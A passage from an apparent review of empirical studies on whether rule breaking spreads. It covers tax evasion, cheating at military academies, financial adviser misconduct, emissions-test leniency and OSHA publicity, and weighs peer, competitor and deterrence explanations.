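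Atzori and Pelligra (2024), in *Framed Norms*, found the same problem in a laboratory. Participants earned money in a task and then declared it for tax, with a 10% chance of an audit. Before declaring, one group read that close to 60% of participants in an earlier study had declared the correct amount. This message may have increased evasion, which Atzori and Pelligra had expected it to reduce, perhaps because a reader can as easily conclude that two in five people cheated. They also found that messages about what people think is right had more influence than messages about what people do, the opposite of HMRC's ranking.

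Another English council, Medway, had much better results when it rewrote its first reminder to households that had fallen behind on council tax. According to the Local Government Association's *Using behavioural insights to collect council tax collection*, a version with a social norm increased payments by 19% compared with the old letter. But a rewritten version that used a diagram increased payments by 13%, so much of the gain may have come from replacing the old letter with a better one. Like HMRC, Medway was writing to people who had already missed a payment.

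Across these cases, a norm message seems to help when recipients are behind on their taxes and the reported rate of compliance is higher than they expected. When the message goes to everyone, people who always comply can learn from it that they have a choice.

### When enforcement reaches people nobody contacted

A second design uses no messages about norms. Researchers test whether people whom the authority never contacted comply more when it contacts or inspects others nearby. Inspectors usually go where evasion is high, so simply comparing places would be misleading. For a valid comparison, the choice of whom to contact or inspect must depend on something unrelated to residents' honesty.

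Rincke and Traxler's study of Austrian television license fees used variation in snowfall to estimate how inspections affected compliance among other households. Snowfall affects how many households inspectors can visit, but it gives residents no obvious reason of their own to start paying. The method would fail if snow changed people's willingness to pay directly, for instance because snowed-in households watched more television and felt they should pay for it. If the method is valid, one extra household complied for every three that inspectors caught, so three detections produced four new payers. That is a social multiplier of about 1.3, which is within the range that the traffic-light experiments implied.

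In a 2020 study by Drago, Mengel and Traxler, also in Austria, households that received no letter were more likely to comply when their neighbors received letters containing a threat, according to J-PAL. The letters were assigned at random, so neither the weather nor the inspectors' choice of route can account for the result.

When a warning to one household increases compliance among its neighbors, the cause could be learning about detection or a norm effect. The household might tell its neighbors about the warning, which would raise their estimate of the chance of getting caught. Or it might start to pay, and its neighbors would follow because paying now seemed more normal. Only the norm effect would be a response to what neighbors do.

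The evidence suggests that neighbors respond more to news of enforcement than to each other's compliance. People cannot see whether their neighbors have paid the license fee, so they would have to learn of it by talking, and someone who explains why they have just paid is likely to mention the letter. The letters that affected neighbors in J-PAL's account were also threats. A threat about one tax can also affect whether the same person pays another. In Argentina, a warning about property tax increased compliance with a sales tax, and in Colombia 13% of the people who received a warning paid other taxes that it did not mention. The warnings reminded these taxpayers that the authorities were watching but gave them no information about other people's conduct.

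A norm effect is still possible, since a neighbor's warning could also remind a household that decent people pay. An experiment could separate this from beliefs about detection by telling a random half of the uncontacted households the true inspection rate. If neighbors' letters had no effect on that half, the effect on the other half would have come from beliefs about detection, but if they still had an effect, neighbors would be influencing each other in some other way.

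### How far tax letters test the claim

Tax authorities have no reason to announce that most people cheat, so the field trials test whether people comply more when told that others comply, but not whether they comply less when told that others cheat. The untested effect may be the larger one. In the traffic-light task, bad examples had much more influence than good ones. If taxpayers are similar, an average effect of 1.4 points for reassuring letters is a poor guide to how much news of widespread cheating would reduce compliance. Coleman's result is an indirect hint that such news would do harm, because if correcting an exaggerated belief about evasion raises compliance, the belief was presumably holding compliance down.

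Paying late also differs from evading tax. HMRC knew exactly what its late payers owed and could eventually seize their belongings, so they could delay but had little hope of avoiding payment altogether. Some had probably forgotten or were short of cash. Hallsworth and colleagues note that late and enforced payment accounts for an estimated 16% of unpaid tax in the United States, so most unpaid tax arises in other ways. Their results are more relevant to an overdue safety course, which the employer knows about and the worker will eventually have to take, than to a falsified inspection log. For concealed violations, the closer comparison is the Minnesota experiment on declared income, where moral appeals had very little effect.

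Fellow taxpayers are peers but seldom competitors. Two plumbers who bid for the same jobs are an exception, because one who takes cash and doesn't declare it can undercut the other. About a third of the main estimates that Antinyan and Asatryan collected come from trials that included businesses, and businesses' responses did not differ reliably from those of individuals. But a plumber who is told that nine in ten taxpayers pay on time learns nothing about the local competitor who affects the plumber's income.

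The letters also come from an institution and describe strangers. People who know each other can share much more than a percentage, including how to evade and whether it worked. Tax schemes do spread this way through families and workplaces.

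## Studies of people placed among rule breakers

People choose most of their friends and many of their colleagues, so a rule breaker whose companions also break rules may have done so before meeting them. Researchers can avoid this problem when something other than personal choice, such as an admissions quota or a company merger, determines who is grouped together. They check whether newcomers placed with people who had already broken rules before they met go on to break more rules than similar newcomers placed elsewhere. The newcomers can't have influenced what their companions did before they met, so this comparison also avoids the reflection problem.

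Shared circumstances are harder to rule out, because newcomers to a group with a bad safety record may also work under the lax supervisor who caused it. A good study also has to separate the effect of colleagues from the effect of the workplace.

### Cheating at military academies

Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, studied graduates of the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies from the classes of 1959 to 2002. Malmstrom mailed more than 4,900 anonymous questionnaires between 1986 and 2005, and 2,060 graduates replied, reporting how often they had broken the academic part of their academy's honor code and how often they had cheated in high school. About 17% admitted at least one academic violation at the academy, and 53% admitted cheating in high school. The researchers treated everyone from the same academy and four-year band of classes as one peer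 group, which gave 33 groups with about 62 respondents each.

Students were not randomly assigned to the academies. An applicant needs a nomination, usually from a member of Congress, who can have only five nominees enrolled at each academy at a time. A place opens only when one of the five leaves, so an applicant who would accept any academy may end up wherever there is a vacancy. But applicants also rank the academies, so students may still have sorted themselves among them.

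Carrell and colleagues tested whether chance alone placed students, in which case a student's own cheating in high school would be unrelated to that of future classmates. The two were strongly related in the first four class bands. In the later seven, the relationship was about half as strong and no longer statistically significant, though not close to zero. It disappeared once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between the academies and for each academy's own trend over time. Their main results changed little when they dropped the early classes.

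They then estimated each student's chance of cheating at the academy as

chance = other factors + 0.13 × (1 if the student cheated in high school) + p × (share of peers who cheated in high school).

The estimate of p was 0.34 in the simplest version and 0.20 with controls for class band and academy trends. At 0.34, admitting one more high-school cheater to a group of 1,000 raises the share of such students by 0.1 percentage points and everyone else's chance of cheating by 0.034 percentage points. That adds about 0.34 cheaters across the group.

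The paper's main estimate is that one more high-school cheater produces 0.33 to 0.47 more college cheaters. Of that, 0.13 is the added student's own contribution, since people who cheated at school are more likely to cheat again. Only the remaining 0.20 or 0.34 is influence on others.

### Where the factor of three comes from

The researchers also wanted to know how many other students start to cheat when one more student cheats at the academy. Classmates influence one another, so the researchers could not directly compare students' cheating with that of their classmates. They used a two-step method that counted only the part of classmates' cheating at the academy that high-school cheating predicted.

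In groups where the share of high-school cheaters was 10 percentage points higher, the share of college cheaters was 4.7 points higher, or 3.3 points with the full controls. A student in such a group was 3.5 points more likely to cheat than their own history would suggest, or 2.0 points with the controls. Dividing the individual increase by the group increase suggests that each additional college cheater leads about 0.75 others to cheat, or 0.61 with the controls.

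Those others influence people in turn, so the social multiplier is 1/(1 − β), or about 2.6 when β is 0.61 and about 3.9 when β is 0.75. The paper rounds this to about three and regards it as a long-run upper bound. The multiplier includes the original cheater, so the number of other people drawn in is between 1.6 and 2.9.

Both headline ranges depend on p, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The division also assumes that high-school cheaters affect their classmates only by cheating at the academy. They might instead affect them by telling stories about what they got away with in high school, whether or not they still cheat. Carrell and colleagues say they cannot tell these possibilities apart. If the stories are what matters, stopping one student from cheating at the academy would stop hardly anyone else, and the multiplier for that kind of intervention would be close to one.

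### Memories of high school

Some of the graduates were describing events from more than forty years earlier. Random memory errors can make the multiplier too large, even though such errors usually weaken a statistical relationship. The multiplier depends on how much stronger the link between high-school and college cheating is among groups than among individuals, and the errors can weaken the individual link more than the group link.

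Errors in students' reports of high school cheating can produce a multiplier above 1 even when students do not influence each other. Suppose half of all students cheated in high school, this raised their chance of cheating at the academy by 21 percentage points, and one respondent in five, at random, gives the wrong answer about high school. Then 80% of those who say they cheated really did, as did 20% of those who say they did not. The two sets of respondents therefore differ in college cheating by only 60% of 21 points, or about 13. The error has the opposite effect on comparisons between groups. If one group truly has 10 points more high school cheaters than another, it reports only 6 points more, so each reported point is associated with 0.35 points of college cheating instead of 0.21. Dividing 0.35 by 0.13 gives a multiplier of 2.7. The actual estimates with full controls were 0.33 for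 groups and 0.13 for individuals.

An error rate of one in five is high, but another flaw has the opposite effect. About 62 respondents represent thousands of students in each group, so the share of high-school cheaters is a rough estimate. That imprecision weakens the measured relationship among groups. It is hard to say which problem is bigger.

The checks that Carrell and colleagues ran on their data are reassuring about some problems, but not about random mistakes in what graduates remembered of high school. When they surveyed the older classes again in 2004, the average answer about cheating at the academy had not changed significantly in 28 of 30 groups. That argues against graduates recalling less cheating as they age. But random mistakes about high school would leave the averages just as stable, and each group had so few respondents that only large changes would have been detected.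 At one academy that supplied its records, honor cases rose and fell with admitted cheating, at roughly one case for every three admitted cheaters. The survey misses people expelled for cheating, but only 1.4% of students at that academy left over honor violations. Graduates from the top quarter of their class replied more often than others, and correcting for this raised p from 0.20 to 0.36.

When classes are compared across time, the controls remove permanent differences between academies and changes common to all three, so the estimate rests on how one academy diverged from the others. If a new superintendent tightened both admissions and the honor system, the next few classes would have fewer high-school cheaters and less cheating, which would look like a peer effect. The results for the later classes are also odd. Shared circumstances should inflate a plain comparison, but it put the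 response to classmates' cheating at only 0.21, not significantly different from zero, while the two-step method put it at about 0.7.

The survey is decent evidence that cheaters made cheating more common around them. It is much weaker evidence that the multiplier was three.

The influence of classmates who had cheated often in high school was 0.58 for students who graduated in the bottom quarter of their class and 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, for those in the top quarter. Weaker students have more to gain from copying answers. They may also feel the competition more, because the academies rank their graduates and a classmate who cheats can push an honest student down the list. Data from the academies therefore cannot fully separate the influence of peers from that of rivals.

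### Financial advisers whose firms merged

Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, used mergers between American financial advisory firms to see whether misconduct spreads from one set of employees to another. A merger gives employees new colleagues they did not choose, whereas vehicle inspectors who change employers choose where to go.

Suppose Firm A and Firm B both have branches in Atlanta and Boston, and only Firm B's Atlanta branch has a history of misconduct. The firms merge and combine their branches in each city. Firm A's Atlanta advisers now work with colleagues from a branch with a history of misconduct, while its Boston advisers get new colleagues from a branch with a clean record. The researchers compare these two groups of Firm A advisers. Firm A's reasons for the merger and the way it pays and supervises its staff apply in both cities, so their effects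 cancel out.

In the working paper, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015) identified 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. They counted an adviser as exposed if the share of new colleagues with a substantiated customer complaint in the previous three years was above 1.14%, the average for all advisers. The usual complaints were that an adviser had traded without permission, traded excessively to earn commissions, recommended unsuitable investments or misled the client about them. Exposed advisers were 38% more likely to have such a complaint in the three years after the merger (37% in the published version).

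About 1.8% of all advisers had a complaint in the three years after a merger, so a 37% increase means roughly six or seven additional offenders per thousand exposed advisers. Most advisers who met colleagues with a bad record did not acquire one themselves. An adviser's own history was a far better predictor of later complaints. Of those with a complaint before the merger, 15% had another afterwards, compared with 1.65% of the rest.

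Dimmock and colleagues tested their result in several ways. In 5,000 simulations that assigned each adviser to a random branch of the same merged firm, the largest effect was less than half the real one. Leaving out supervisors made no difference, nor did having a supervisor with a record. If poor controls at a branch were responsible, the effect should be stronger for advisers from the acquired firm, who usually move into the acquirer's offices, but it was about the same for advisers from both firms. The effect also held when they compared branches of the same firm within a single county. These tests come much closer than the academy survey to separating the influence of colleagues from that of the workplace.

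*How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018) defines misconduct as a customer complaint that the adviser either settled for at least $10,000 or lost in arbitration, so the records contain only what customers noticed and pursued. If clients of a merged branch with a bad reputation were quicker to complain, some of the apparent spread of misconduct would reflect more complaints rather than more misconduct. But an adviser who learned from new colleagues how to avoid detection would not appear in the records.

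Dimmock and Gerken estimate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through peers, a multiplier of 1.59. In the model with a constant response, that corresponds to a β of about 0.37, which measures the response to the group's average and is unrelated to the 37% rise in risk. They also found that colleagues seldom make a dishonest adviser more honest, so bad examples had more influence than good ones, as in the traffic-light experiments.

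### Tax shelters, audits and exams

Families are another group that people do not choose. *Social Networks and Tax Avoidance* (Alstadsæter, Kopczuk and Telle, 2019) examines a tax shelter in Norway. Before a 2006 reform that would tax dividends and capital gains, more than 8% of Norwegian shareholders moved their shares into new holding structures that postponed the tax. Eligibility depended on whether a shareholder's stake in a firm passed a threshold. People just above and just below the threshold are otherwise much alike, so the study compares the relatives of those who could use the shelter with the relatives of those who could not. When one family member used it, others became more likely to do so. Because the shelter was legal, the study shows how tax avoidance spreads and is only indirect evidence of how rule breaking does.

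Two Italian studies infer peer influence from how much groups differ, without tracking who met whom. Individual differences cancel out in large groups, so the group averages should be nearly equal if people decide independently. The averages spread out if people influence one another, because one person's behavior then shifts the whole group.

Groups also differ for reasons other than influence, such as a lax local office. The method removes these differences by comparing how much the averages of small and large groups vary. Suppose individual conduct has a variance of 100. Without influence, individual differences alone give the averages of groups of 20 a variance of 100/20 = 5, and those of groups of 50 a variance of 100/50 = 2, so the gap between the variances is 3. With a social multiplier of 3, each individual difference has three times the effect on the group average. The variances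 become roughly 45 and 18, and the gap is 27. This is nine times the gap without influence, and the square root of nine gives the multiplier. Lax offices don't affect the gap if they add the same variance to small and large groups. If they add more to small groups, the gap widens and the method shows influence that does not exist.

Galbiati and Zanella (2012), in *The tax evasion social multiplier*, applied a contrast of this kind to audits of about 80,000 small businesses and professionals in Italy and found a multiplier of about 3. In an earlier version, they acknowledge that the method avoids some of the worst problems of measuring neighborhood effects only by imposing its own restrictions.

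Lucifora and Tonello (2015), in *Cheating and Social Interactions*, studied Italy's national school tests, for which the testing body sends an outside inspector to a random sample of classes to oversee the test and the marking. Cheating should be rare in inspected classes, so their scores show how results vary when pupils work alone. By comparing the spread of scores with and without inspectors, Lucifora and Tonello estimated that interaction between pupils more than doubled the effect of cheating on class averages. This amplification was larger where pupils came from similar backgrounds, and Dimmock and colleagues likewise found somewhat stronger effects between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity. Inspectors were assigned at random, so they did not systematically go to more honest schools. But they also watched the marking, so some of the difference may come from teachers who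 helped their pupils in classes without an inspector.

### Comparing the sizes

These results and those from the earlier experiments span a wide range. The last column shows how strongly individuals would have to respond to the group's average to produce each multiplier.

| Conduct | Source | Multiplier | Implied response (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at military academies | Carrell and colleagues | 2.6 to 3.9 | 0.61 to 0.75 |
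| Tax evasion by Italian businesses | Galbiati and Zanella | about 3 | about 0.67 |
| Cheating on Italian school tests | Lucifora and Tonello | above 2 | above 0.5 |
| Misconduct by financial advisers | Dimmock and Gerken | 1.59 | 0.37 |
| Unpaid license fees in Austria | Rincke and Traxler | about 1.3 | 0.25 |
| Jumping a light on a screen | Gächter and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.19 |

The three largest estimates come from comparing groups, which tends to count unmeasured differences between the groups as influence. Glaeser and colleagues got a multiplier of 8.2 for crime from a similar comparison and did not believe it. The three smaller estimates come from studies that tracked what people did after their companions, neighbors or screen changed. The difference in estimates may therefore be due more to the methods than to the settings.

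However, the settings also differ. Cadets live together for four years, while most people who saw circles jump a light saw them once. Cheating at the academies was often a joint activity. The survey asked about high school in terms of "receiving or passing academic information," which involves two people. If one student persuades a friend to share answers, the survey counts two cheaters, though neither could have acted alone. The same applies to pupils who copy from a neighbor. A person can skip a safety check alone, so the multiplier for solitary breaches is probably closer to the 1.2 to 1.6 in the lower rows.

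### Method, detection or norm

The Norwegian shelter result is most consistent with relatives learning a method from each other. Those who used the shelter broke no law and had no inspector to fear, so the most useful thing they could pass on was that it existed and how to set one up. A change in what the family thought acceptable could have contributed, but it is not needed to explain the result.

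Galbiati and Zanella attribute the Italian evasion to limited enforcement. In their model, as in Ferrer's, evaders protect one another by overstretching the local tax office, so the effect would last only until the authority added auditors. But the overstretched office is an assumption of the model, and the size of the multiplier can't confirm it, because evasion that spread through imitation or shared accountants would also make the group averages differ more.

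Carrell and colleagues reject the same explanation for the academies and argue for a shifting norm. At the two academies with less cheating, students who knew of a suspected cheat were less likely to tolerate it and more likely to report it. But the honor system relies on such reports for enforcement. The Air Force Academy's code has cadets promise not to cheat "nor tolerate among us anyone who does" (quoted in an earlier draft, Carrell, Malmstrom and West 2005). A cadet surrounded by people who will report cheating has good reason to stay honest even without caring about their disapproval. Three academies are also too few to show much about what is associated with low cheating.

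The result for financial advisers is the hardest to explain if people simply comply more when they think they are more likely to be caught. Every colleague with a bad record in that study had, by definition, been caught. News that inspectors had caught someone made Austrian households more likely to pay, yet working beside someone who had been caught made advisers less honest. One difference is that these colleagues still had their jobs. Advisers may have learned from them that people can be caught and stay employed, which would lower the expected penalty even if advisers also came to think detection was more likely.

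Advisers may also have learned techniques from their coworkers. After regulators expelled the brokerage Stratton Oakmont, many of its advisers moved to other firms, and Dimmock and colleagues recount that their new coworkers soon began to commit similar frauds. A more relaxed attitude toward cheating clients would not by itself explain why the new coworkers chose the same kind of fraud. Dimmock and colleagues list learning, norms and advisers' concern about how they rank against coworkers as possible channels. The last would make coworkers partly rivals.

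The best argument for norms comes from comparing cities. *The Geography of Financial Misconduct* (Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman, 2015) found that cities with more financial misconduct by companies also have more political corruption and more ethically questionable but legal behavior by doctors. Weak local enforcement could not explain either pattern, because non-local authorities prosecute the corruption and the doctors' behavior is legal. Cities ranked similarly on misconduct among companies that had to find new auditors after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, and these companies probably faced similar scrutiny wherever they were. Misconduct in a city's dominant industry also predicted misconduct among local firms outside it. Those firms had little to lose from their neighbors' cheating, so pressure from rivals is an unlikely explanation. But companies did not end up in these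 cities at random, and people who don't mind cutting corners may prefer to live and work where others do the same.

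## Company records where firms compete

The cadets and financial advisers were influenced mostly by peers. Competitors create a different pressure, because a company with laxer rivals can lose business by following the rules. The employer may respond by telling staff to be lenient, setting targets that they can meet only by being careless, or hiring and keeping people who bend rules. Employees may also decide on their own that a rule matters less because people at other companies ignore it. Retraining a mechanic will achieve little if the pressure comes from a garage owner who fears losing customers.

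Vehicle inspection is a good setting for studying both peer and competitor effects, because states record the result of every test along with the station and the inspector.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, car dealers and gas stations to test car emissions. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station cannot attract customers by charging less. Most stations also repair cars, which is worth far more to them than testing. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, cite an estimate of $2,200 a year to service and repair one model of Jeep, and garages typically keep about half of such a bill. Car owners also reward leniency. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year.

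The researchers analyzed 28 million tests that 11,423 stations carried out between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. The average station had 1.6 competitors that close, and nearly half had none. They compared pass rates, adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area.

About 93% of cars passed. Each extra neighbor raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points, which means that roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail passed instead. The first neighbor had about three times this effect. The effect also varied with the kind of car and station:

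| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra station nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | +0.09 |
| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Ordinary makes | +0.11 |
| Luxury makes | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Stations that test only their owner's vehicles | −0.82 |

Competition raised pass rates only for cars from 2000 or earlier, which points to cheating. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before a test, but this also resets several indicators that switch back on only after a lot of driving. The state allowed two unset indicators on these older cars and only one on newer cars, so erasing the codes works better on the older ones.

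The result for luxury cars suggests that stations became more lenient to compete for customers. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations, so a station has less to gain by passing their cars. If mechanics had simply picked up lax habits from nearby stations, they should have become more lenient with every make.

Bennett and colleagues also use stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of police departments and utilities, as a comparison. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell by 0.8 points for each additional station nearby. Areas with many stations must therefore differ from areas with few in some way that the researchers did not measure. If that difference also lowers pass rates at public stations, competition has a larger effect than they estimated. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot be certain competition is the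 cause, because stations choose where to open.

New stations responded to neighbors about four times as strongly as established ones. They need customers quickly because 40% close within a year, and they cannot offer an introductory price. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead a "race to the bottom". However, a new station with no neighbors passed about one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. The researchers estimate that newcomers are more lenient than established stations only when they have five or more neighbors, which is unusual.

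Competition from stations within 0.2 miles also seems to explain only a small part of the cheating. The researchers calculate that about 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no station had had a competitor that close. Studies they cite, mostly of an older test that was easier to fake, estimate that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Even the lower figure would mean nearly half a million fraudulent passes in New York. But stations further away also compete for customers, so the total effect of competition could be much larger.

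The study has a more basic limit as a test of whether people break rules because their rivals do. It counts all rivals, lax or strict, and does not measure what anyone believed about them. Lenient rivals probably explain part of the result, because an owner whose car has failed gains most by going elsewhere if another station is likely to pass it. But a garage might also go easy on customers because they could take their repairs elsewhere, however strict the other garages are.

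### Inspectors who change stations

If competition makes a station lenient, that may affect how its inspectors test cars. Pierce and Snyder (2008), in *Ethical Spillovers in Firms*, checked whether the same inspector passed more cars at a more lenient station. They studied 1,104 inspectors in a large northern state who worked at more than one station in 2003 and 2004. They measured each station's leniency from tests by the inspector's coworkers, so that the inspector's own habits did not affect the measure.

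When inspectors changed stations, their pass rates shifted by about a fifth of the difference between the two stations' rates. If an inspector went from a station that passed 85% of cars to one that passed 95% of similar cars, the inspector's own pass rate rose by about two points. The change came almost at once and did not grow after the first month. Pierce and Snyder interpret this as inspectors responding to the new workplace rather than gradually changing their view of what is right. They cannot tell whether the cause was company policy, coworkers' norms or pay.

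Bennett and colleagues cite this result as evidence that leniency is mainly the station's decision. They add that stations pay inspectors almost entirely by the hour, and that undercover investigators have seldom found individual inspectors taking bribes. But if owners told inspectors how lenient to be, a newcomer's pass rate would soon match the other inspectors' rate, and it moves only a fifth of the way. Inspectors' own habits may account for much of the rest, in which case stations differ largely because they employ different people.

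Rough measurement could also explain why the figure is so low. Many stations are small, so their pass rates depend partly on luck, which weakens any measured response to them. At stations with more than 1,000 tests over the two years, inspectors moved about two-fifths of the way. Pass rates at larger stations are more reliable, but those stations may also have firmer rules. The measured influence could instead be too large if inspectors who had already decided to be more lenient looked for lenient employers.

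Coworkers' influence probably explains only part of the effect. On nearly half of the days in the data, a station had only one inspector on duty, with no colleague to watch or copy.

Employers can also make a station more lenient by keeping lenient inspectors and losing strict ones, without changing anyone's behavior. In a study of several thousand inspectors, Pierce and a co-author found that inspectors who passed cars fraudulently stayed in their jobs longer, as did those who worked at fraudulent stations. Owners may have valued the fraudulent inspectors for bringing customers back, and inspectors comfortable with cheating may have been happier at those stations.

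### When a nearby employer makes the news

The emissions studies cover customers who want the rule broken. Workplace safety rules protect employees, and the best evidence on them is about the effects of publicly exposing a company.

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a common rule for when to issue press releases about employers it had fined. The threshold was a fine of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the others. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared cases on either side of the threshold to see how publicity about one employer affected others. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so employers had little chance to negotiate their fines below it.

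Inspectors found an average of 2.3 violations each at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers when the original fine was just below the threshold, and 0.4 fewer when it was just above. But crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.4 by 0.24 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a fall of 73%. These figures come from Johnson's *Online Appendix*, where the margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, so the effect could be much smaller than 73%. Within 50 kilometers, the fall was 30%.

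Johnson concludes that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) explains the calculation. In the three years after a press release, OSHA inspects about 311 other workplaces in the same sector within 50 kilometers. Violations at those workplaces fall by 30%, while an earlier study found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives about 194, and the difference from 210 is presumably due to rounding. The margin of error on the 30% alone would allow anything from about 50 to 340 inspections. The result also depends on the area counted, as Johnson's earlier working paper (2017) included only workplaces within five kilometers and put the equivalent at 40 or more inspections.

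Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety to credit a press release for the improvement, and he doubted that the effect would last. Comparing fines on either side of the threshold answers most of the first objection, and the improvement was still there two to three years later. The violation counts could also mislead, because OSHA records violations only where it inspects, and accidents or complaints prompt many inspections. But the working paper found nearly the same fall in violations when it looked only at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. It also found 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or several hospitalizations in areas where the fine had just crossed the threshold.

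### Deterrence or a norm

After a press release reported that a company had seriously broken safety rules, similar companies nearby complied better. Compliance also improved among households near those that Austrian license-fee inspectors caught. Any tendency among the companies to copy the violator was therefore weaker than the effect of seeing it exposed.

Managers may have feared an inspection, or they may have feared the publicity itself. Johnson favors the second explanation and tests one version of the first. If managers had learned from the press release which rules OSHA was enforcing most strictly, violations of those rules should have fallen most. Violations of the rules named in the press release and violations of all other rules each fell by about 0.22 per inspection. But the named violations were less common to begin with, so they fell by a larger percentage, about 25% compared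 with 15%. The test does not rule out that managers were learning about OSHA's priorities.

The evidence from unions is stronger. A press release reduced violations at workplaces within ten kilometers by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were common, but made no difference where they were rare. Johnson suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly demands from workers, who can make better use of bad publicity when they have bargaining power. Customers can react too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after an OSHA press release about it. The school also reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients worried more about being named than being fined.

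Deterrence seems to explain the effect of publicity better than normative beliefs do, and much of that deterrence seems to come from workers and customers. Publicity could also remind managers that other people disapprove of unsafe workplaces, but it is not obvious why that reminder would work only near strong unions, unless people there also care more about safety.

A competitor's exposure might also have made guardrails more affordable for builders bidding for the same jobs, but Johnson did not measure which workplaces competed with each other.

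### When competition makes companies safer

More competition does not always mean more rule breaking. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarizes a study in which companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety, had lower injury rates, and tended to tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals. Companies that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterward, but the effect was significant only for those under competitive pressure. Companies facing competition can therefore lose business over misconduct that customers dislike and find out about.

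This fits the emissions results if the effect of competition depends on whether customers want the rule broken. A driver with a polluting car wants to pass the test, and the smog mostly harms other people. Few customers want workers to be injured, although some will accept a lower price without asking how the company cut it. The two studies also measure competition differently, so customers' wishes may not fully explain the difference in results.

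Thanassoulis (2022) reaches a related conclusion with a mathematical model. Markets with many small competitors are not prone to misconduct if companies respond to newcomers by specializing, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. Emissions stations have little room to specialize because the state fixes both the price and the content of the test. Mechanics are also unlikely to have a strong emotional response to a little more smog.

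Tax evasion differs again, because it saves the company money and customers need not know. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cai and Liu that linked competition to tax avoidance among Chinese manufacturers. The link fits the idea that companies under pressure cut whatever costs they can, but does not show that they were reacting to rivals who avoided tax.

According to Bennett and colleagues, a 2010 study by Snyder found that competing liver-transplant centers exaggerated how ill their patients were, admitting them to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. Because rival centers did the same, patients ended up about where they would have been on the list if every center had been honest. As in the doping game, the cheating still had a downside, in this case the unnecessary care.

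### Orders, customers and beliefs

Test records can reveal cheating. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that the number of cars with a given emissions reading dropped sharply at the legal limit. When the state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Engines do not improve that quickly, so inspectors or mechanics were probably adjusting the results.

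But a test record does not show why someone cheated. It would look the same whether a mechanic erased a car's fault codes because the garage owner said to, because the customer could not afford a $500 repair, or because the station across the road would pass the car anyway. Written instructions, pay rules or interviews might separate these reasons, but none of these studies had them.

An inspector paid by the hour gains little directly when a customer comes back, unlike a player in a laboratory tournament, who wins the prize personally. The station's owner gains years of repair work. If inspectors nevertheless pass more cars when other stations are close by, the pressure probably reaches them through the owner, who can give orders and decide who keeps a job. The OSHA results also mainly concern employers, because OSHA fines companies and many of the violations, such as missing guardrails,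 are for managers to fix.

In a small garage, however, the owner and the inspector may be the same person. Stations in the 2003–2004 data had an average of 1.6 inspectors on duty a day, so some of the leniency probably came from owners who did inspections themselves and felt the competitive pressure directly.

Employees may also respond to rivals directly, without their employer asking, when their own standing is at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Edelman and Larkin in which professors fraudulently downloaded their own papers to raise the download counts when they faced competition and comparison with colleagues.

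The records are therefore better evidence that competition puts pressure on workers through their employer than that it influences them directly, at least for workers on a fixed wage. They provide less evidence about people who share in their company's success, such as a salesperson on commission or an employee who owns shares. These people's financial stake is somewhere between the hourly inspector's and the garage owner's, and they could lose money when a laxer rival wins business, even if no manager mentions it.

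## Surveys of athletes, students and workers

Company records rarely show what people believe about their colleagues or rivals, so researchers rely on surveys. Most survey people only once, asking about both their own conduct and other people's, so respondents may project their own conduct onto others. Doping researchers have worked hard on this problem, partly because they cannot easily find out how many athletes dope.

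### What athletes think other athletes do

In a survey, 609 Australian elite athletes and coaches estimated on average that about 19% of athletes used performance-enhancing drugs, though only 1% to 2% of drug tests come back positive. Moston, Engelberg and Skinner, in *Self-fulfilling prophecy and the future of doping*, asked 312 Australians aged 12 to 17 about doping in elite sport, and their average estimate was higher, at 28.8%. Young elite athletes gave much the same estimates as teenagers who were not athletes, so their estimates were apparently not based on what they had seen in training. The sports named most often were athletics, weightlifting and cycling, all of which have had widely reported scandals.

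Petróczi and colleagues cite a survey of Finnish Olympic athletes in which nobody admitted doping, but 37% of endurance athletes and 42.5% of power-sport athletes said they personally knew someone who doped. Such percentages could occur even if few athletes dope. For example, if 2% of athletes dope and each athlete knows 25 others well, about 40% of athletes will know at least one user.

*Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of a British study by James and others, which asked athletes how many people they knew and how many of those people used doping. Known users made up 3.9% of the athletes' acquaintances and suspected users made up 21.4%, so most of what athletes believe about doping seems to be suspicion.

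### Counting dopers without identifying them

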